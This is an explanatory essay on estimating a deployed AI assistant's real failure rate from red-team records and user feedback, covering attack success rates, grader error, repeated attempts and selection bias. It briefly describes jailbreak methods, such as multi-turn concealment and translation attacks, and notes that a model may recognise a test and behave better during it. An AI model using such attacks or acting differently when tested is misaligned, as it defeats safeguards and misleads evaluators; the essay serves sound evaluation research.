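# Inferring How a Deployed AI Model Behaves from Red-Team Results and User Feedback

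## Red-team records, user feedback and the behaviour of a deployed model

Companies that offer AI assistants to the public collect records of those assistants' failures. Some come from red teams, people or programs that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Others come from users who press a thumbs-down button or write in to complain. Developers and outside auditors want to use these records to estimate how often the assistant fails in everyday use. But the records are not a random sample, because red teams write prompts they expect to work and users report only what bothers them enough. The share of failures in the records can therefore be very different from the share in ordinary use. Pollsters who rely on volunteers and ecologists who rely on sightings by the public have the same problem, and much of the statistics relevant to AI records comes from their fields.

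Users usually interact with a *deployed system* rather than a bare model. The system includes the model, its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), the tools it can call, such as web search, and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Red teams do not always test the whole system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and found that developers sometimes gave expert testers a version without its safety guardrails, so those testers' findings came from a version the public does not use.

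A *turn* is one assistant reply, together with everything before it in the conversation. The *traffic* is all the turns of a stated product in a stated period, and the description needs care because a study may leave out some of the product's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study of whether a developer can forecast misbehaviour before release. Williams and colleagues counted only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded enterprise accounts, programmers' access through the API and conversations with file attachments. They acknowledge that their rates best describe the conversations they included.

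A *failure* is a turn that shows unwanted behaviour the investigator has defined in advance, such as harassing text or pretending to have searched the web. A *grader*, human or machine, decides whether a turn is a failure. Williams and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader and had it label only the last reply in each conversation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat graders as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the criteria people care about. The *failure rate* is the share of turns in the traffic that are failures. It is usually given per 100,000 turns because the percentages are awkwardly small; 0.05% is 50 per 100,000.

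### What the records contain

A *red-team record* is a prompt or conversation that somebody made to provoke a failure, with the system's reply and a label. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 of these records, made by 324 paid crowdworkers whom Anthropic had told to "make the AI behave badly". Each worker wrote a short note on the plan of attack and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker scored the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers were given no definition of "harmful" and used their own judgment.

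These records are a poor basis for estimating how often the model misbehaves. Attackers rated their own success, with one score for each conversation rather than each turn. The assistant gave two replies per turn, so it had twice as many chances to go wrong as it would have with an ordinary user. Ganguli and colleagues chose this setup partly because the extra chances sped up the search. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers, so the collection mostly reflects their habits.

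Red-teaming aims to find failures, so none of this is a fault in the work. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Feffer and colleagues quote, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They also cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red-teaming has traditionally supplied qualitative information, such as which weaknesses exist and which kinds of attack work. People have only more recently come to rely on it for numbers, chiefly the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. This is seldom an estimate of how often the model fails in real traffic. A red team does its job well when a large share of its prompts succeed, so the better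 it does, the further its success rate rises above the failure rate in that traffic.

*User feedback* means the ratings, flags and complaints that users choose to send about a reply. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, and found that 32 asked for user feedback. Typically the user gives a thumbs up or down, and the product then often offers a short list of preset complaints, a box for free text, or both. Nearly all of those 32 asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback. The preset lists always covered quality (relevance, accuracy, tone) but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products kept a separate "Report" option in another menu.

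A thumbs-down is therefore very different from a graded failure. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users, some who were asked to imagine a potentially harmful reply ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for another place to report it. Participants also disagreed about whether the buttons below a reply referred to that reply or to the whole feature. A vote also reflects the user's opinion of the answer, and Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) observe in *Reading Between the Lines* that a user can be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

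Votes are also scarce. Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns by 372 developers, or 0.6%. It is hard to accept that such votes represent the whole traffic, though Frik and colleagues describe user feedback as a representative means of monitoring a system. Their description may be fair in comparison with the opinions of trained annotators, since the votes at least come from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs votes about Anthropic's assistant Claude, explicitly cautions that the voters are "a self-selected subset" and that the conversations they rate may differ systematically from typical usage.

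### Where the randomness lies

Survey statisticians classify data sets by how their units were selected. The *inclusion probability* of a turn is the chance that it enters the data set. In a *probability sample*, every unit has a known inclusion probability above zero. If a program draws 10,000 turns from a log of 10,000,000 and gives every turn the same chance, each inclusion probability is 1 in 1,000. The chances can differ between turns, but the investigator must know them. Any other sample is a *non-probability sample*, and this includes both red-team records and user feedback. A turn that a user might have flagged had some chance of being flagged, but nobody knows what it was. Most red-team prompts were never in the traffic, because somebody wrote them for the test.

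*Design-based inference* is valid because the investigator selected the sample at random. The population is a fixed list. Each of the ten million turns either is a failure or is not, and only the draw is random. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, give the example of a researcher who shuffles a list of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia and surveys the first three about their membership. Every group has a 3 in 10 chance of inclusion. Another shuffle could have produced a different three groups and a different average, but the researcher did the shuffling and so can work out how much such averages vary. The method needs no assumption about how membership varies from group to group. *Bayesian Analysis of Finite Populations under Simple Random Sampling* credits the foundations to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *The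 potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information* notes that the inference covers only units that had some chance of selection. Aronow and colleagues add that even a survey assumes, usually without saying so, that a unit's answer does not depend on which other units the researcher approached, or in what order. This assumption is easy to accept for logged turns, since the assistant wrote its replies before anyone sampled them.

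The validity of *model-based inference* comes from an assumed model of the outcomes, the selection, or both, rather than from a random draw. For instance, an analyst might assume that every health question has the same unknown probability of ending in a failure, estimate that probability from the turns at hand, and use it to predict the turns nobody looked at. The randomness is then part of the assumed process. One version, which *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) traces to Royall in 1970, treats the population as one outcome of a "superpopulation" that could have turned out otherwise. The Bayesian version puts a prior distribution on the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. Aronow and colleagues call such notions "largely allegorical". That seems a little harsh for AI systems, because a language model commonly picks its words by a random procedure, so the same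 prompt can produce a failure one time and a harmless answer the next. But randomness in the reply does not explain why a red team chose one prompt over another, or whether the choice was ignorable (unrelated to failure once the analyst has allowed for the recorded features of a turn) or informative (related to failure even then). Model-based inference lets an analyst use data that nobody sampled at random, but a wrong model gives a wrong answer, often without any sign of it in the data.

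The distinction between random and non-random samples is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) relays a survey task force's conclusions that inference from any survey, random or not, relies on some modelling assumptions, and that no single framework covers all of non-probability sampling. An auditor with red-team records therefore has no single correct procedure to follow, and has to state which assumptions the result depends on.

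### An invented example

Suppose an assistant produces 10 million turns in a week, each involving ordinary use, a health question, or a deliberate attempt to get around the assistant's refusals. Suppose also that a red team has tried 2,000 prompts on the same deployed system, with one reply to each, and that the grader makes no mistakes. All the numbers are made up.

| Kind of turn | Turns in the week | True failure rate | True failures | Red-team prompts | Red-team failures | Red-team rate |
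|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 9,000,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Health questions | 950,000 | 0.2% | 1,900 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Attempts to get round refusals | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 0.048% | 4,800 | 2,000 | 308 | 15.4% |

The assistant fails 4,800 times in the week, or 48 times per 100,000 turns. The red team's raw failure rate is 15.4%, or 15,400 per 100,000, which overstates the rate in traffic by a factor of about 320.

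The gap has two causes. The first is the mix of prompts, since attempts to get round refusals make up 75% of the red team's prompts and 0.5% of the traffic. If the red team had kept its mix but used typical prompts of each kind, it could have expected about 61 failures in 2,000, a rate of 3%. The rest of the gap comes from the red team's skill. Its health questions failed ten times as often as those of real users, and its attempts to get round refusals failed five times as often. Sorting the traffic by kind of prompt reveals the first cause but not the second.

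The zero in the first row misleads in the other direction, because ordinary use accounts for 900 of the failures, nearly a fifth, and the red team saw none of them. With a true rate of 0.01%, a tester would need about 10,000 typical prompts to expect a single failure, so seeing none in a hundred prompts gives almost no information about the rate.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compare production rates for the model GPT-5.4 with its results on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, a test built from real user prompts that had earlier drawn bad behaviour from a model. These are not strictly red-team prompts, but they were selected for the same property. Harassment appeared in 21.0% of replies on the test and in 63.4 per 100,000 turns in production, a ratio of about 330. For violent content the figures were 16.9% and 13.7 per 100,000, a ratio above 1,200; for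 sexual content, 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000, a ratio of about 60. No single factor therefore converts test rates into production rates. The order of the failures also differed, since sexual content was the most common of these three in production and the least common on the test. Non-violent wrongdoing did not appear on the test but occurred in 11.4 of every 100,000 production turns.

In the invented case, the logs may show how many turns of each kind there were, and the red team provides the last three columns, but the analyst doesn't have the two columns headed "true". The available data alone would fit a failure rate of 5 per 100,000 if the red team's prompts were far nastier than anything users type, or 500 per 100,000 if ordinary use fails more often than a hundred prompts could reveal.

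## What is to be estimated, and what a red-team result shows by itself

The 308 failures that the red team recorded in the invented example leave the failure rate in traffic wide open, but they can settle a different question. Statisticians call the exact quantity that an investigator wants to know the *estimand*, and people who cite red-team results tend to have one of four in mind:

- whether the deployed system can produce a certain failure at all
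- how often a stated population of attacks succeeds against it
- its failure rate in present traffic
- the failure rate that a model not yet released will have once the public uses it

In the example, the system can fail on health questions and on attempts to get round its refusals. Its failure rate in traffic is 48 per 100,000. The success rate of attempts to get round refusals depends on who makes them. It was 20% for the red team and 4% for the 50,000 attempts that users made that week. The next model's failure rate is still unknown because it has no traffic yet, and users may bring it different work or learn new attacks.

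Without further assumptions, a red-team record can show only that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". One harmful reply is enough, however odd the prompt and however the tester came to think of it. But someone must check that the tester used the same system as the public, including its guardrails, and that the reply really is a failure. It is easy to mistake a harmless reply for a failure when an automatic grader screens many replies. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100 harmless replies, so a person has to read the transcript. Two thousand prompts without a failure don't show that failure is impossible, because a prompt nobody tried could still cause one.

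### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rates are often reported without defining the population of attacks they are meant to describe. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate, and in their framework an investigator must specify three things to define what it estimates (the estimand). The *success criteria* determine which replies count as the unwanted behaviour. The *distribution of goals* sets which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each gets. The *conditions* are what the attacker has to work with, for instance whether they can tune their attack on the target system or must prepare it on another model. The test itself then uses a list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals and a grader in place of the criteria.

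Two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if their estimands are comparable and the stand-ins are accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show the new drug is better. They find comparisons of this sort in well-cited work on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

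A list of prompts can misrepresent what it is meant to test even when its labels look right. One published set has ten requests under "political activities", supposedly forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such a list shows little about safety. Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because the prompts in one category may be harder to refuse than those in another. The red team in the invented example succeeded ten times as often with attempts to get round refusals as with health questions, but part of that difference may reflect how well it wrote each kind of prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if the requests in each category followed the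 distribution of real users' harmful requests, but few test sets meet that condition. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that two popular ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, overuse blatant trigger phrases such as "commit identity theft", and argues that even unskilled bad actors rarely write like that.

The effect of an imperfect grader can be written down. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. For one attempt per request, the rate the grader reports will on average be

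TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. On the first system, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies. On the second, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

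Graders' results differ widely in practice, and many studies do not define what their grader was supposed to detect. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and 23 gave no definition of harm. They then ran eight graders on the same 1,040 replies, which a single attack had elicited from two versions of Meta's Llama model. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader made the older model look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for the newer one), and another made the newer model look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5% for the older one). Only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Human labels showed little difference between the models (4.2% against 5.0%), but they all came from the first author,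 so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

The graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that the human found. High overall agreement is easy to reach when most replies are refusals, and it is not very reassuring if the graders disagree on most of the successful attacks.

The gaps can be much wider than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the reply was counted 2.7%. When they read the 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The information given to the grader also matters.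 *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that one grader's verdicts on the same saved replies moved by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it was given the original harmful request or the disguised version. For automated red-teaming tools, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) report in *When Scanners Lie* that results vary by up to 33% in either direction because of the grader.

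### One attempt or fifty

Even if every attempt is graded correctly, interpreting an attack success rate requires knowing its denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rate is usually the share of *goals* the attacker achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. Many studies make several attempts at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. An investigator could correctly report either 2% or 64% for the same model and the same prompts. The 64% applies to an attacker who can try 50 times and recognise a success. The 2% is closer to a failure rate, which is measured per turn.

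Real comparisons have mixed the two. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one study that reported 89% success for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an established rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, under 49 different settings of the model, and a scoring program chose which one to grade. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. To see how much repetition alone could do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies unusually random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The most effective jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

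Nguyen and colleagues found much the same at an ordinary setting. When the same kind of model answered each of 50 plain requests once, none of their three graders counted a success. After 100 answers to each request, the graders found at least one success for 50%, 80% and 100% of the requests, respectively. From their own informal reading, the researchers put the share at about 42%.

The formula behind the 64% can convert a best-of-fifty rate back into a rate per attempt only if every request has the same chance of success, in this case 2%. If instead one request in fifty always succeeds and the others never do, the average attempt still succeeds 2% of the time, but the best-of-fifty rate is also 2%. Real cases usually fall somewhere between these two, and one rate can change while the other stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's replies,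 the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose. More randomness had lowered the chances of success for many requests but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it, and even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that most jailbreaks have adjustable settings, such as the template or the number of conversation rounds, and that success also varies substantially with these settings. They want researchers to publish the spread of success rates across configurations instead of the result from one.

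Users receive replies, so a claim about deployment should be based on the share of replies that are harmful, but a published figure may not be detailed enough to calculate it. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 test prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the company had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 replies could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

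### A clean result

If a test finds no failures, the observed failure rate is zero. Few people would believe that the true rate is exactly zero, but a simple calculation gives an upper bound on it.

Let each of *n* independent trials fail with probability *p*. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so the investigator solves

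(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 520 prompts would occur less than one time in twenty.

In the units of the invented example, 0.57% is 574 per 100,000, twelve times the failure rate of a system that fails 4,800 times a week. The red team's hundred ordinary prompts give a looser bound. Zero failures in 100 gives an upper bound of 2.95%, which over nine million ordinary turns is consistent with about 266,000 failures, when there were really 900. Even that bound assumes that the hundred prompts are a random draw from ordinary use and are independent of each other. Prompts built from a common template carry less information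 than their number suggests.

Kaur uses the same formula to work out when a clean result is informative. If a model fails on 1% of prompts like those in the test, a set of 520 will come out clean only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate. If the model fails on 0.1%, the set will come out clean 59% of the time, and the investigator learns little from a clean result. Reducing that 59% chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Each time the failure rate is ten times lower, the test needs ten times as many prompts, so very rare failures call for other methods.

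Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security firm. Its harm rates are assumptions, some based on sparse published estimates, and its conclusions about which existing test sets are large enough depend on them. Kaur acknowledges this, and also that the mathematics is elementary. The bound dates back at least to a 1983 medical paper and holds regardless of who applies it.

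### From test prompts to traffic

The bound of 0.57% applies to prompts like those in the test. Kaur argues that without a further premise, the clean result places no upper bound on the failure rate in traffic. The argument needs only a possible case. Suppose an assistant gets every question about drug doses wrong when the question is in Portuguese, and the test set has no such questions. The test will come out clean however large it is. The failure rate in traffic will be at least the share of turns that contain such questions, and the test result is compatible with any share.

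The missing premise is a *linking assumption*, a stated claim that connects results on the selected prompts to results on the traffic. One possible assumption is that the system fails on test prompts at least as often as on real turns. If so, the bound for the test prompts also applies to the traffic. This is plausible when the red team's prompts are meant to be harder than anything users type, but a red team can only write prompts for weaknesses it has thought of. In the invented example, the assumption holds for the record as a whole, since the system fails on 15.4% of test prompts and 0.048% of real turns. However, an analyst who sees only the red team's results cannot check this, and a clean record from the same team would look just as reassuring if the system's weakness were one the team had not tested.

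Kaur also compared two test sets, AdvBench and the 400 prompts of HarmBench, with real use, represented by 9,089 opening queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of the texts in two ways, one based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries, lower by a factor of more than three on both measures. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

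This makes a linking assumption harder to take for granted, but it can't show how wrong the assumption would be, because prompts that share few words can lead to the same failure and a model can treat near-identical prompts differently. Kaur also acknowledges that the 9,089 queries come mostly from ordinary use, and an attack benchmark *should* look different from that. For deliberate misuse, the relevant distance is the one to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. The complaint in *Intent Laundering* about blatant wording suggests that this distance may not be small either.

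### Campaigns, and attacks that work on everything

Human red teams seldom work through a fixed list of prompts. A tester tries something, reads the reply and adjusts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run only one trial for the purposes of the bound, because each prompt depends on the replies before it. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

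With *n* = 1, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 95%, which is too high to be useful. Five clean campaigns lower it to 45%. Entering the hundred prompts as a hundred trials would give 2.95%, which is badly misleading.

A skilled campaign can still be far more informative than a single prompt from a list, if it finds failures much more often in unsafe models than in acceptable ones. Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that the campaign finds a failure in a model whose risk is too high, and *q*₀ for the chance that it finds one in a model whose risk is acceptable. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). The values below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and the last column is the factor by which the odds fall.

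| Success against unsafe models (*q*₁) | Success against acceptable models (*q*₀) | Clean campaigns | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

An auditor who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10% after one clean campaign of the kind in the top row. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence, if the aim were to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The campaign in the bottom row has the same attack success rate against unsafe models but provides no evidence, because it works equally often against safe ones. It nearly always works on both, so a rare failure is probably due to chance.

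The same reasoning applies when an attack succeeds. A success multiplies the odds by *q*₁/*q*₀, which is 9 in the top row and only 1.06 when the rates are 90% and 85%. If an attack breaks every model on the market, its success on this model proves that this model can fail too, but gives almost no reason to think it is worse than the others. A reported success rate of 90% is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has run the same procedure on models whose risk is known.

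Measuring *q*₁ and *q*₀ is difficult. To measure *q*₁, Kaur proposes a *positive control*, a reference model that is known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect them. Measuring *q*₀ requires a model that everybody agrees is acceptable, which is harder to find. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The rate measured on the reference model would then make a clean result on the real target look more convincing than it is.

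### Whether red-teaming was ever meant to yield rates

Many practitioners would say that these criticisms are misplaced, because an exercise meant to find weaknesses should not be expected to give a rate. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop held by that Georgetown University research centre, takes this view and states that red-teaming in its present form gives no quantifiable result about a model's risks. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their criticism to red-teaming that only looks for examples.

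The objection seems right about the purpose of red-teaming. A team that hands over a list of reproducible failures, and claims nothing about their frequency, only needs to show that those failures are possible. But most of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed report success rates, and CSET itself observes that people often treat what red-teaming indicates about how a model might fail as a guarantee. A developer who cites a low success rate as a reason to release a model is making a claim about frequency, whatever the red team intended.

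Red-team records may still be useful for estimating rates despite the objection, but the analyst has to add an assumption about how the red team's prompts relate to what users type. To defend that assumption, the analyst needs to know how those prompts came to be in the record.

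## How red-team prompts and user reports come to be selected

Two things determine how many failures end up in a set of records: how often the system fails, and how likely a failure is to enter the records compared with a harmless turn. To keep them apart, let *Y* be 1 if a turn is a failure and 0 if it is harmless. Let *S* be 1 if the turn is in the data set and 0 if it is not, and let *X* stand for the features the analyst has on record, such as topic and language. Then

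P(*Y*, *S* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *X*) × P(*S* | *Y*, *X*).

P(*Y* | *X*) is the failure rate among turns with particular features, which the analyst wants to know. P(*S* | *Y*, *X*) is the chance that such a turn enters the data, which may differ between failures and harmless turns. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, take this factorisation from *On the Validity of Inferences from Non‐Random Samples* (Smith, 1983). The factorisation holds for any data set without assumptions, but the analyst sees only the selected turns and so must make assumptions about how they were selected.

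Selection is *ignorable* when, among turns with the same recorded features, failures and harmless turns have the same chance of entering the data. The share of failures among the selected turns with those features is then a fair estimate of the rate among all such turns. Selection is *informative* when the chances differ even among turns that look alike on record. The size of the resulting error follows from the factorisation. If the odds of failure are the number of failures per harmless turn, then

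odds in the data = odds in the traffic × (chance that a failure enters ÷ chance that a harmless turn enters).

If failures are ten times as likely as successes to enter the data, the odds of failure in the data are ten times too high. Collecting more records in the same way does not help, because the ratio stays the same. Elliott and Valliant give the example of the 1936 US presidential election, when the magazine *Literary Digest* gathered 2.3 million postal responses and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state but two. Most respondents owned cars and telephones or subscribed to the magazine, and Roosevelt's poorer supporters were underrepresented. Several pollsters with far smaller but more representative samples predicted the winner correctly.

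An analyst also needs *overlap*, which means that every kind of turn in the traffic has some chance of appearing in the data. Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, gives the strict version, which requires every unit in the population to have an inclusion probability above zero. Overlap is needed even when selection is ignorable, because a perfectly fair selection of English conversations contains no information about Portuguese ones.

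Elliott and Valliant divide coverage into the population of interest, the part that the collection method could reach, and the part it does reach. For user feedback, these would be all turns, the turns in products with a feedback button, and the turns of people who ever press it. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected never asked for feedback, so a failure in one of them cannot produce a thumbs-down.

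### When an analyst can ignore the selection

In Zhang's restatement of Smith, an analyst can ignore how a sample was selected if the analyst's model of the outcomes is correct for the population and selection is non-informative, so that the pattern in the sample is also the pattern in the population. Random sampling makes selection non-informative. Smith thinks the most important argument for random sampling in science is that it removes personal choice, and with it the possibility of subjective bias.

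Smith paid particular attention to *quota sampling*, in which interviewers must find a set number of people of each kind but choose the individuals themselves. Red-teaming is similar when a manager asks for 400 health questions, because the testers choose the questions and pick ones they think will make the model fail.

Even when a design is properly random, an analyst who doesn't know all of it may be unable to ignore how the data were selected. Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and informative designs in survey sampling inference*, consider designs that depend only on *design variables*, features the sampler knows for every unit in advance, and never on the outcome. The sampler has all of these variables and can ignore the selection when fitting a model. For an analyst who lacks some of them, the same design can become informative, meaning that the selection can no longer be ignored.

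In the invented example, suppose the developer draws 1,000 turns at random from each of the three kinds and gives an auditor all 3,000 without labelling them by kind. The sample will contain about 42 failures, 40 of them from attempts to get round refusals, so the auditor finds a failure rate of 1.4%. The true rate is 0.048%, so the auditor's figure is 29 times too high, even though nobody looked at outcomes when choosing the turns. If the developer also supplies each turn's inclusion probability, the auditor can weight each turn by the inverse of that probability and will get the true rate on average.

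Sugden and Smith's main condition is that, given the design information available, the analyst learns nothing more about the design variables from knowing which units were sampled. When it holds, the analyst can ignore the selection when studying how outcomes depend on features and when predicting unobserved units. Simple random sampling always satisfies it. A weaker condition is that the outcomes in the sample depend on the design variables only through the information the analyst has. This is enough to study how outcomes depend on features, but not to estimate a population total. For instance, an auditor who knows the kind of each of the 3,000 turns, but not how many of each kind the traffic contains, can estimate that health questions fail 0.2% of the time but cannot work out the overall rate of 48 per 100,000.

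Sugden and Smith illustrate the difference with an example from the statistician A. J. Scott, in which the sample is a single unit and the outcome is, on average, proportional to the unit's size. The sampler might pick the unit at random, always take the largest, or give larger units a better chance. The analyst's estimate of the ratio of outcome to size is the same in all three cases, but the prediction for the population total is not, because if the sampler took the largest unit, all the others must be smaller. A failure rate in traffic is a population total divided by the number of turns, so the analyst needs the stronger condition to estimate it.

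All of this assumes that the analyst knows at least what sort of design was used. Sugden and Smith remark that when the selection mechanism is unknown, as in quota sampling, the analyst needs further assumptions. The mechanism is usually unknown for red-team prompts and user reports.

### How red-team prompts get into the record

Prompts written for a test fall outside this theory, because the estimators Zhang reviews all assume that the sample contains only members of the population. But ignorable selection can be extended to them by assuming that a red-team prompt fails as often as a user's turn with the same recorded features. This assumption is false in the invented example if the only recorded feature is the kind of turn, because the red team's health questions fail 2% of the time and users' health questions fail 0.2% of the time.

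Recording more about each prompt might solve the problem. Suppose some health questions are tricky, perhaps because they rest on a false belief about a drug, and the system fails on 4% of tricky questions and never on the rest. If half of the red team's 400 health questions are tricky, it would get 8 failures, as it did. If 5% of users' 950,000 health questions are tricky, the traffic would contain 1,900 failures, which is also the right number. The red team's preference for tricky questions would then explain the whole tenfold gap in failure rates. Selection is informative if an analyst has recorded only that the questions are about health, but it becomes ignorable once the analyst also records which ones are tricky, both in the red team's list and in the traffic.

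What testers look for when they choose a prompt matters, as does whether anyone records it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming data sets. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for the ones that succeed. They judged a search mainly by its attack success rate and by the breadth and variety of attacks it covered. They generally had no target population of users in mind when writing prompts or evaluating results. An analyst who later wants to match such prompts to real traffic may find that nobody recorded the features needed to do so.

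Some of the participants' choices depended on the topic. One favoured requests for illegal advice over requests for fake news about celebrities because he considered the former more serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench test set because he disagreed with their labels. An analyst can allow for such choices if the topics are recorded. But ten of the 22 participants reused existing data sets, which also reflect the choices of the people who made them, and those choices may be hard to trace.

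The interviews also point to a problem with overlap, because nineteen of the participants worked only with single prompts. One who studied longer conversations said that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after several turns that conceal the purpose. A collection of single prompts, however large, cannot include failures that take several turns to develop.

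Testers who hold longer conversations adapt to the replies they get. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisations also adapted whole exercises, using the results of early rounds to decide which risks to examine next. They also found that testers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful replies were easy to get, so areas requiring more complex attacks may have gone untested.

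Testers can adapt their prompts to earlier replies without making selection informative. If the log contains every prompt and reply in order, the analyst can see most of what the tester was reacting to and include the earlier replies in the statistical model. The analyst cannot do this if the record contains only the last, successful prompt, because the failed attempts are missing.

Keeping prompts because they succeeded is the most damaging form of selection, because the choice depends directly on the outcome. One participant in the interview study took adversarial prompts from existing conversations and kept only those that a safety classifier judged to have drawn a harmful reply. The failure rate in such a collection is 100% by construction. Milder versions also have a large effect. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts, 20 of which make the model fail, and keeps those 20 but only one in ten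 of the rest, the record will contain 20 failures in 118 prompts, or 17%, when the real rate was 2%.

Sending the kept prompts to the system again removes the part of this error that comes from random variation in the system's replies. If all 1,000 prompts had the same 2% chance of success, the 20 kept for succeeding would succeed 2% of the time on average when sent again. But if 20 of the prompts always work and the others never do, all 20 will succeed again, because they are harder for the system to handle than the ones the tester discarded.

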